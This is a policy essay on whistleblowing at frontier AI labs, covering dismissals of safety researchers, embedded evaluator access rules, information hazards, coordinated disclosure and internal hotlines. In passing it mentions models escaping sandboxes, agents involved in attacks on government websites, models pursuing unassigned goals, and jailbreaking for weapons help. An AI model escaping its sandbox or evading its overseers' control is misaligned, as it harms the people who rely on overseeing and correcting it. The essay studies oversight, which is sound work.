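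Korbak and Balesni would have a stronger claim if OpenAI punished them for something they said inside the company. The Journal reportedly said they had campaigned internally to keep AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. As safety researchers, they probably count as "covered employees" under SB 53. If one of them warned a manager with authority over the matter that a particular model posed a specific and substantial catastrophic risk, the law could protect that warning even if OpenAI had broken no rule. A general argument for monitorability would not be enough.

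No such warning has become public. If the three have records of one, its date would matter, because California presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days after certain protected reports. For a dismissal on 1 October, that period would start on 3 July and include the whole investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Wang also helped to popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. A July petition that used the term drew 394 signatures from OpenAI employees. The company evidently did not dismiss everyone who signed, which suggests that signing alone did not lead to dismissal. Wang's more prominent role may still have counted against her.

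The letter of 8 October cannot have caused the earlier dismissals. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations to admit outside auditors, preserve monitorability and keep an open culture of dialogue with the rest of the safety field. That agreement is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive, because a company can endorse a policy and still dislike how an employee pursued it.

The most useful evidence would be the rules that OpenAI had given staff by August on what they could tell METR, and the messages that OpenAI considers violations. If one of the researchers had broken a written instruction by sending METR details of an unreleased model's design that it did not need, the company would have a good case for discipline. If the messages mostly answered METR's questions about the attack, and colleagues on the same investigation wrote similar ones without getting into trouble, it would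 be much more likely that the leaking allegation was a pretext. OpenAI probably has most of this material, and METR has some of it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### What staff may say to outside assessors

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company was expanding this work when it dismissed Korbak and the others. On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for testing and seven principles for evaluators, one of which was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

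These principles set out what OpenAI wanted from assessors, but employees also need to know which questions to answer, who can approve an exception, and whether a quick message outside company systems is acceptable. In addition to the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its models, according to EconoTimes. A researcher could have been dealing with the same outsiders on both projects without knowing whether something cleared for one was cleared for the other.

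On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and included a protocol for discussions with employees. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and METR is due to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. This makes it less likely that the company wanted to punish contact with evaluators as such, though it may have wanted much closer control over it.

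The terms of embedded assessments vary. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these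 terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the pilot, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Suppose a researcher who is not on the approved list mentions to an Apollo assessor over lunch that a model escaped its sandbox in 4 of 50 attempts. The assessor has to involve OpenAI before discussing it properly, so the company may learn who raised the subject. Apollo might then find the test result in records it can already see and publish it. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the result and, if OpenAI refuses, report the refusal. The public could then learn that OpenAI refused to answer a question, but perhaps not that a model had escaped. A researcher who wants to stay anonymous would do better to go to the Attorney General.

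There are reasonable arguments for these limits. Assessors may work with several competing labs, and an employee who talks to an assessor could accidentally reveal a secret. Asking the company to confirm a statement also guards against gossip and misunderstandings. The rules are also clear, which is much of what the dismissed researchers asked for. An employee who is not on the list now knows that a conversation with Apollo has to go through OpenAI.

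Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This helps assessors who already know whom to ask, but does little for an employee whose concern nobody has thought to ask about.

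Rules for four assessors also don't cover many of the people safety researchers talk to. Redwood and most university researchers are not part of the pilot. An OpenAI employee who discusses monitorability with one of them at a conference still has to judge when an ordinary professional conversation becomes a breach.

### A safety executive dismissed for another stated reason

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led the team that wrote the usage rules for its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had reportedly warned colleagues that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were not effective enough, and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

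According to the Journal, OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, not of leaking. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. It has not published the complaint against her or the findings of any investigation, so outsiders cannot judge the allegation.

Beiermeister objected inside the company, and California law can protect internal objections if they reach a manager or someone else with the authority to act. Her objections were also more closely tied to existing law than a general warning about AI, because many statutes cover child exploitation and the protection of minors from sexual content. Protection would depend on whether she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking one of those laws or, since the feature had not launched, was already acting unlawfully in preparing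 it.

In a leak case, the alleged misconduct and the alleged whistleblowing are often the same act. Here they are separate, so a court could examine the discrimination complaint without deciding whether the executive's warnings had revealed company secrets. It would ask when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings. OpenAI's explanation would be much easier to believe if the complaint came before she objected to adult mode and someone with no stake in that product investigated it.

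## Reporting dangerous AI capabilities without spreading hazardous information

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Mikita Balesni both said they removed sensitive details before sharing documents outside OpenAI. A detail can be sensitive because a competitor would profit from it, because it would embarrass the company, or because someone could use it to hurt people. An employee who reports a danger needs to distinguish these cases, because the risk of someone getting hurt may be a reason to withhold a detail even from an official who has promised to keep it confidential.

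### Hazardous, secret and embarrassing information

Discussions of this problem usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition is so broad that almost anything a lab wants to keep quiet is an information hazard to the lab. Bostrom's list includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's secrets, an "embarrassment hazard", and even the risk that someone reveals a football score before you watch the match.

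Hazardous information here means true information that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. The prompts that got a model to give usable help with a biological weapon are hazardous, and the lab would want to keep them secret anyway. The layout of a lab's computing cluster is normally secret but not hazardous, and the fact that managers knew about an incident for months is embarrassing but not hazardous.

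Companies often give safety and commercial reasons for secrecy together. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish evaluation results "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. Lawfare notes that several bills on AI transparency would let developers redact documents to protect either public safety or trade secrets. California's SB 53 also allows this, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. An employee who knows that a passage redacted "for public safety" contains only a poor test score can therefore report that redaction, and the state can check the claim against the unredacted text.

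### Separating the claim from the details

A warning can claim that a model gave useful help with biological weapons in a test without including details such as the questions, the answers and the method of getting past the model's refusals. Public warnings mostly consist of claims. The anonymous employees who spoke to Mills described models that were hard to control, and Jacob Coxon told New York's councillors that leading companies cannot keep AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not assign, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Neither statement contains anything an attacker could copy, but there isn't much in them for an official to check.

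A report can be specific without being hazardous. Dates, document titles, scores and the names of decision-makers help an investigator a great deal but are useless to someone building a weapon.

Even a claim without technical details can carry some risk. Bostrom describes an "idea hazard", in which a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. For example, just showing that a nuclear bomb is possible helps others build one. He also describes an "attention hazard", in which someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. If an employee announces that a commercially available model can help with biological weapons, attackers learn which model is worth trying.

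How much this matters depends on what people already know. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it said publicly that it could not rule out its new model helping people with basic technical training make such weapons. Another general claim of this kind adds little, but one that identifies an overlooked gap in a defence could add a lot. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise it. A lab that sues an employee over a two-line warning may draw more attention to the warning.

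### The argument from danger

Some people think AI secrets are too dangerous for whistleblower exceptions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some information inside AI labs could help someone kill many people.
2. A whistleblower exception would put that information in more hands.
3. Employees cannot reliably judge which details are dangerous.
4. Nobody can take the information back once it has spread, and the harm could be far greater than the good a report does.

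If all four hold, the law should let labs punish any disclosure of such information, whatever the motive.

The first premise is hard to deny, since labs test their models for this kind of ability. But it applies to only a small part of the information labs hold, and it doesn't justify punishing someone who reveals that a published score was false.

Whether the second holds depends on who receives the report. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which supports such laws, warns that a statute protecting public disclosure too broadly could help bad actors or foreign powers copy dangerous capabilities. A confidential report to an official informs only a few more people. But officials can be careless, as the accidental posting of the FDA's surveillance records showed, and government systems are targets for attack. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI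 companies to police themselves*, lists US government agencies' websites among those involved in attacks by OpenAI's agents.

The third premise is stronger than it looks, even though the employees are often experts. Suppose 100 of them know a dangerous detail, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. This is a better argument for requiring a second opinion than for silence. If each employee also needed the agreement of a reviewer who made mistakes independently at the same rate, the chance would fall to about 1%.

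The fourth premise leaves out the harm silence can do, which can also be irreversible. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a test showing that a model can, "with a little jailbreaking" (getting round its safeguards), be extremely helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. Anyone who gets past the safeguards can then get the details from the model, so punishing an employee who told an official does little to keep them secret.

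The argument therefore supports a ban on publishing hazardous details and strict rules on who may receive them, but it doesn't justify removing protection from confidential reports that omit those details. A lab could still object that any exception encourages staff to copy dangerous files as evidence. The law can address copying separately, since courts already protect some reports without protecting the copying done to support them.

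### When the details are the evidence

Leaving out the details doesn't work if the dispute is about the details. Suppose a lab admits that its model answered questions about a pathogen but says the answers were wrong and therefore harmless. A specialist has to read the answers to settle this, because the scores alone aren't enough.

Evidence of a dangerous AI capability can be illegal to possess. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and points out that someone who finds that an image model produces child sexual abuse material may break the law by keeping or submitting an example. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this. The paper's own system asks about such material at the start and directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of taking the report through the ordinary form. A hotline for AI employees could similarly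 ask whether their evidence contains dangerous instructions before letting them attach anything.

In other cases, even saying that a capability exists reveals too much. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) describes a hypothetical biological design tool whose products get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Announcing this would reveal the gap before anyone had closed it, so a private warning to the people who can fix the checks has to come first.

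### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers have long faced this problem with software flaws. They tell the maintainers privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes this procedure for flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Maintainers may have fixed others without telling the company. Even so, this suggests that AI can now find flaws much faster than people fix them, so publishing every detail on a fixed date could expose a lot of unrepaired software.

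Software vulnerability disclosure gives AI labs a useful sequence of steps and a deadline. Without a deadline, a company could keep a problem quiet by never fixing it. But a lab cannot always remove a dangerous ability from a model, and it can't recall weights that someone has already copied. The deadline should therefore apply to the claim and the company's response, while the hazardous details stay private as long as they remain dangerous. Software disclosure also relies on the finder being able to approach the company safely, but an AI employee may be accusing the manager who would receive the report.

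*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a government coordinator who receives reports of dangerous AI abilities and passes important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. In its example, outside biosecurity researchers test an AI design tool and find that it has a dangerous ability. They tell the developer, and if the developer doesn't report it, they can tell the coordinator through a whistleblowing channel. A group led by the defence and health departments then verifies the finding in a laboratory and works on better checks and medicines before the public hears about it.

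The proposal also recommends a shared severity scale that officials would use to decide whether to monitor a problem or act immediately. An employee could then report a capability as "high" without describing it. Each level would need a numerical definition, because otherwise one official might take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000. The proposal partly relied on reporting duties under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The federal government does not appear to have appointed such a coordinator since then.

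A flaw in one company's model may affect its rivals' models too. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for developers to tell each other about significant risks, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI can send one report to many developers and agencies at once. This suits ordinary flaws but would be a bad way to send a model's hazardous answer, because each additional recipient could leak it.

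### Whistleblowers who hold classified information

A 1998 law sets the procedure that American intelligence employees and contractors must follow to report an "urgent concern" involving secret information to Congress. They first report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If not, the employee or contractor can approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

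Employees at AI labs could put hazardous details in a separate appendix to their reports, so that an official can act on the main text without opening the appendix. An intelligence officer divided a complaint this way in August 2019, when writing to the congressional intelligence committees about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The complaint had a classified appendix and a letter that the officer believed was unclassified on its own. The public could later read the letter, while parts of the appendix stayed redacted.

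The inspector general in this case found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's legal advice, at first withheld it from the committees. Whoever controls the secure route can delay a report, so an AI lab should not be the only body able to decide whether hazardous evidence reaches a regulator.

The 1998 law would not normally cover staff at a private lab, and most of a lab's secrets are not classified. But American law treats information about designing nuclear weapons as restricted even when a private company produces it. A researcher whose model produced such information might commit a crime by passing it to the wrong person, even with good motives. A researcher in that position should speak to a lawyer experienced in secrecy laws before describing the model's answer to anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)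 directs insiders to Whistleblower Aid, a legal organisation with that experience.

### Confidential incident reports

Pilots and others in aviation can report mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions before removing identifying details. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. Its main lesson for AI is that people may speak more freely if the office that receives reports is separate from the office that imposes penalties and employs people who understand the subject.

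*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that AI developers report safety-critical information to government and to each other, and that independent experts receive key parts and advise both government and developers. SB 53 similarly requires companies to send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must let only staff with a need to know see the reports about internal use of the companies' models.

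Officials can check companies' reports and employees' reports against each other. If an employee says that a test failed in March, an official can see whether the company's confidential summary mentions it. Koch's main objection to self-regulation is that a company can leave out such a failure when it alone decides what to report.

### Third Opinion and similar services

An employee may first want to know whether a worry is reasonable. AIWI's free Third Opinion service, still running in July 2026, lets people at AI labs ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion* page, the employee submits a general question through Tor, software that hides a user's location. AIWI helps refine the question, finds independent experts and relays their answers, which can take several weeks. Experts must agree to confidentiality terms before they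 see anything, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI gives the example of "Tom", whose lab does not publish its model evaluations. He asks whether a lab should publish them, without naming his own. AIWI helps him rephrase this to ask under what circumstances labs should publish evaluations and what leading labs already do. He can then compare the answers with facts that only he knows.

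The service is well suited to questions about standards, such as how many testers a safety evaluation needs. The expert can't judge whether a particular answer about a pathogen is correct, because they never see the answer. AIWI advises users to consider whether a well-informed colleague who read the question could guess where it came from. The safest questions are therefore rather general. AIWI also says it cannot guarantee anonymity.

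If the concern remains, AIWI puts the employee in touch with lawyers and other support organisations with whom conversations are legally privileged. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes another service, Psst.org, where insiders can deposit information and get help before deciding whether to become whistleblowers. This could suit a memo about a misleading score, but insiders should not deposit hazardous instructions there, because that creates another copy that someone could steal.

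### A misreported biology test

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a California lab helps run a 40-question biology test on a model, and specialists grade the answers. In its published framework, the lab promises extra safeguards if more than 20% of the answers would give serious help to someone making a weapon. The graders judge that 11 of the 40 answers would, or 27.5%. A manager then drops five of those 11 because the graders disagreed about them. The lab publishes a score of 6 out of 35, or 17%, and releases the model without the extra safeguards. The evaluator believes the lab has misreported the test.

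| | Public statement | Report to a regulator | Briefing to a cleared specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main point | The score leaves out five answers that would have put the model over the lab's own limit | The same, with who dropped the answers and when | Whether the five answers would give serious help |
| Evidence | The lab's published framework and score | Versions of the test plan, grades by question number, the manager's message | The five questions and answers, and the grading guide |
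| Left out | The subjects, questions, answers and testing method | The text of the questions and answers | The evaluator's name and anything else the specialist doesn't need |
| Setting | Any | An official channel | A secure room, preferably at the lab |

The report to the regulator might settle the matter without including any biology. If the manager added the rule about disputed answers to the test plan the day after the scores arrived, the regulator has good evidence of a misleading statement. If the rule was in the original plan, the lab has a reasonable defence. The evaluator can list the relevant documents by title and version, which avoids most of the problems with copying them.

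The specialist is needed if the lab says the five answers were harmless. If at least three of them would give serious help, the score is at least 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, which exceeds the limit. The regulator needs to know only how many answers would give serious help, so the specialist can read them on a computer without a network connection and report only that number.

A security clearance shows that a government has vetted someone, but it does not entitle that person to see a private lab's files. The regulator should therefore choose the specialist and arrange access. If the evaluator e-mailed the answers to a friend with a clearance, American whistleblower law would probably not protect the disclosure, and the e-mail could leak.

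The public statement is the riskiest option for the evaluator, because the main American statutes would not protect it. Attackers would also learn from it that a model already on sale may lack necessary safeguards, so the evaluator should normally wait until the regulator and the lab have had a chance to act. Before taking any of these steps, the evaluator could ask Third Opinion when a lab may leave disputed answers out of a published safety score.

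### Who can receive the details securely

The authorities that may lawfully receive a report are not always equipped to store hazardous evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* said that a clear reporting process could help prevent the misuse of disclosed information. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had gone further and asked for a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, warning that there might otherwise be no clear chain of command for handling them. California's Attorney General does not appear to have published a procedure for hazardous technical material, so the evaluator should assume the state's hotline is suitable for the report but not for the five answers.

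Federal agencies are better equipped to keep secrets but have no obvious channel for these reports. The FBI has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office and can handle classified material, but its agents are more likely to be interested in an imminent attack than in a disputed grading rule. The Energy Department is the natural recipient for nuclear information. In 2025 the Commerce Department told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate AI models for biological and chemical weapons risks, so the center should have relevant expertise, but it is not a whistleblower office.

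In Europe, the AI Act requires AI Office staff to keep documents sent through the office's encrypted tool confidential. Encryption protects a file in transit but does not ensure that the person who opens it can recognise a dangerous protocol or store it safely, so an employee should use the tool to ask before sending one. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for chemical and biological risks, but it does not appear to be on the official list of regulators to which workers can make protected disclosures.

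In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that any agency receiving AI disclosures have ready access to technical experts, and have systems that keep the report and the whistleblower's identity confidential. They advise against legal protection for whistleblowers who go public, which they call unprecedented in the United States. That is roughly true for private companies, but the law for federal employees protected Robert MacLean, an air marshal who went to a journalist.

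No American authority appears to offer a channel designed for private-sector employees to hand over hazardous AI evidence. Until one does, the five answers are probably safest on the lab's own secured servers. The evaluator can tell the Attorney General where the answers are and warn that they should not be sent by e-mail. The Attorney General can then order the lab to preserve them and can send a specialist to read them there.

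## Internal reporting policies and anonymity at frontier AI developers

An internal channel is a route inside the company for raising concerns, such as a hotline, a designated officer or a board committee. It conflicts with security less than any other route because the evidence can stay on the lab's own servers, where a recipient with the right access can open it. But the complaint goes to the company it concerns, so employees will want to know who there learns their name.

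### Anonymous and confidential reports

Nobody at the company knows who made an anonymous report, while a few people know who made a confidential one and promise not to tell anyone else. Anonymity protects an employee even if the recipient is careless or disloyal. Confidentiality makes investigating easier, because the investigator can interview the employee and watch for retaliation. It also leaves proof that the company knew who had reported, which an employee usually needs to win a retaliation claim.

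A hotline can hide a reporter's name, but the details in the report can still identify them. Suppose a lab with 5,000 staff receives an anonymous report that a manager changed the number of sandbox escapes from "4 of 50" to "none" in the final version of an evaluation. Access logs show that 22 people opened the draft with the original figure. The report quotes a remark from Tuesday's meeting, which six of the 22 attended. Software on company laptops shows that two of those six visited the hotline's website that week. The lab has narrowed the search to two people without using the hotline's own records. If the reporter had left out the remark and used a personal phone, the access logs would still have narrowed it to 22.

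Writing style can narrow the list further. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested software that compared anonymous blog posts with known writing by 100,000 authors. Its first guess was correct in more than 20% of cases. A lab with 22 candidates and years of their messages would have a much easier task, although a match would not prove authorship. An employee can disguise their style by having a language model rewrite the report, but if they use the lab's own chatbot, the lab may have a copy of the request.

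OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that the company cannot access metadata that would identify anonymous users of its Integrity Line. That promise does not cover employees' laptops or the logs of who opened a document. The policy links to the line's public address but also contains what looks like an internal company shortcut, and using it could leave a record on OpenAI's systems. Managers can also notice when employees learn about a reporting channel. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, at least one former insider at an AI company said that managers automatically found out who had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

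When very few people know a fact, a confidential report to someone independent may protect the employee better than an anonymous one. The recipient can remove identifying details, such as a remark from a small meeting, request every test report from that quarter rather than just the relevant one, and interview everyone who read it. An anonymous reporter has to work out alone which details could identify them, and each answer to a follow-up question may reveal more. But confidentiality depends on the recipient, who is usually paid by the company.

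### What six developers tell their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have published dedicated reporting policies. Most of what outsiders know about the rules at Google, Meta and xAI comes from codes of conduct and from answers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies. The institute collected these in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). The entry for Microsoft relies mainly on its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025. The table gives the date of each policy or survey, and practice may have changed since.

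| Company and date | Who may report, and on what | To whom | Does the board see it? | Reports to authorities allowed? | Retaliation barred? | Outcomes published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy of January 2026 | Staff and anyone else providing services; misconduct and AI safety | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security, anonymous line | Only some cases | Yes, without telling OpenAI | Yes | No |
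| Anthropic, policy of March 2026 | Employees and directors, apparently also research partners; breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer; anonymous form | Substantial cases, under the 2025 scaling policy | Yes | Yes | No regular figures |
| Google, including DeepMind, survey of November 2025 | Employees, contractors, suppliers and research partners; legal breaches and AI safety | Board members, ethics officer, Compliance, Legal, HR, outside party | The board or its audit committee shares oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
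| Meta, survey of mid-2026 | "Covered individuals"; general misconduct, with AI rules in development | Internal channels; AI reports end with the governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Not stated | Apparently | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, framework of February 2025 | Employees; the framework and AI governance | Existing company channels, anonymously if they wish | Not stated for individual reports | Not stated in the framework | Yes | Annual statistics, as of mid-2026 |
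| xAI, survey of November 2025 | Employees; breaches of law | Managers, Legal, HR | Not stated | Yes, to a competent regulator | In general terms | No |

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the first that any frontier developer published, was three pages long. The current version is 13 pages and treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. The company investigates misconduct to determine whether someone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation.

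There is a reasonable argument for this, because whether a risk is acceptable is often a matter of judgement that an investigator cannot settle by interviewing witnesses. But the two categories overlap. Failing to follow OpenAI's safety framework is an example of a safety concern, while intentionally violating its AI safety policies is misconduct. The researcher in the constructed case may know that the published result is wrong without knowing whether the manager intended the error. Compliance's choice of category could then determine whether anyone formally investigates.

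The same policy asks staff to report leaks. Its examples of misconduct include giving confidential information to the media, using unapproved communication channels, and taking documents outside OpenAI's systems "unless protected by law". Employees can report misconduct to the security investigations team, which also looks for leakers, and Security may lead the inquiry.

OpenAI had written down its rule on unapproved channels by January 2026, months before it asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang about their Signal chats. This makes the company's explanation for dismissing them somewhat more credible, although the policy does not specify what safety researchers may tell an outside evaluator.

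OpenAI reported broader protection to the Future of Life Institute than its policy provides. The survey asked whether companies protect disclosures to outside parties such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "full" protection but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The policy says that public disclosure may be protected in limited circumstances under EU law, but includes no similar statement for staff in California. OpenAI (2026) also forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

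Anthropic's published policy covers much less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that other, unpublished policies deal with legal violations and ordinary misconduct. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was co-founder Jared Kaplan when the policy came out. The officer also helps decide whether Anthropic is complying with its scaling policy, so a report of noncompliance may criticise the officer's own judgement. Reports about the officer go to the president instead, but this helps only if the employee realises that the officer is involved.

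In July 2026, Anthropic described three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and the anonymous form for breaches of the scaling policy. The company now treats that policy as voluntary and uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53, which requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting process. The published documents do not make clear whether staff should use the same form to report a breach of the SB 53 framework.

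Meta's planned AI rules have a similar problem, because every AI report would eventually reach the executive in charge of AI. An employee who thinks that executive is rushing a release would have little reason to report it. Meta's treatment of a former employee may also discourage reports. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, wrote a critical memoir. After Meta invoked a non-disparagement agreement from her departure, an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches the order.

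xAI disclosed the least protection of the companies surveyed. In November 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report anonymously, but that its policy named no technical measures to protect their identity, set no deadlines and listed no specific forms of retaliation. Google described much stronger rules in the same survey. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and that employees could go to regulators if it missed those deadlines. Without the policy itself, outsiders cannot check this.

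### The campaign for publication and the grades

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories, including former AI company staff and academics, began asking labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's first level of transparency requires a public policy that explains who is protected, who investigates reports and how long investigations take. The second requires evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously, and how many people leave the company after reporting.

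One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025). AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. Anthropic released its policy that December, and OpenAI released the longer version of its own in January. The Information reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

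AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous version. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to provide an update within 30. It may also contact the employee 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases to ask about retaliation. AIWI still saw no right of appeal, no clear independence from executives and no public figures on outcomes. Outside the EU, the policy does not require the employee's consent before the company shares their identity.

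The Future of Life Institute graded whistleblowing policies on 29 features, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Microsoft was not among the nine companies in the institute's index. The scores are a rough guide, because the institute combined public documents with companies' own answers and gave 0 where it had no information. Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI without publishing its policy. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although under its policy Compliance can exchange messages with anonymous users of the Integrity Line.

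All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work and for having an outsider certify them. A lab with an excellent policy could still have a hotline that nobody trusts, and its published documents would not show this.

### What studies of hotlines have found

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether hotlines work by contacting those of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about four kinds of alleged misconduct. At about 20% of the companies he ran into an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an e-mail address that bounced or incorrect instructions. Executives at those companies may well have believed that a lack of reports meant there was no misconduct to report.

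His test measured whether a company would receive a report and respond to it, but not whether it would investigate honestly or protect a real employee. Still, a lab could easily repeat the test by sending its own hotline a message every few months.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analyzed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, using records from the hotline provider NAVEX. As AIWI notes, more reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. In a 2018 article about the research, Stubben and Welch wrote that each standard deviation of extra reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

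The study is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a badly run company. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since honest managers may both encourage reports and obey the law. The study also measured harm through fines and litigation, so its figures would not include a model repeatedly escaping its sandbox if no law was broken and no one was injured.

A survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells hotline software, gives a more direct but less reliable estimate. Among the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. The companies estimated this themselves and could not count undiscovered misconduct.

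Reporting internally also has risks. AIWI cites figures indicating that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two figures describe different populations, because the first covers only people who received awards. If the populations were the same, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC (95/75 divided by 5/25). Part of the difference arises because a company cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

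A working hotline may also help security teams by preventing some leaks. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked extensively with whistleblowers and says almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media. He mostly meets people whose companies failed them, so his experience cannot show how often internal reporting succeeds. But it suggests that some leaks begin as internal complaints that nobody dealt with.

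### Safety teams and auditors promised for 31 December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. Microsoft is not among them. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but it is not yet known whether they will mention reports by employees.

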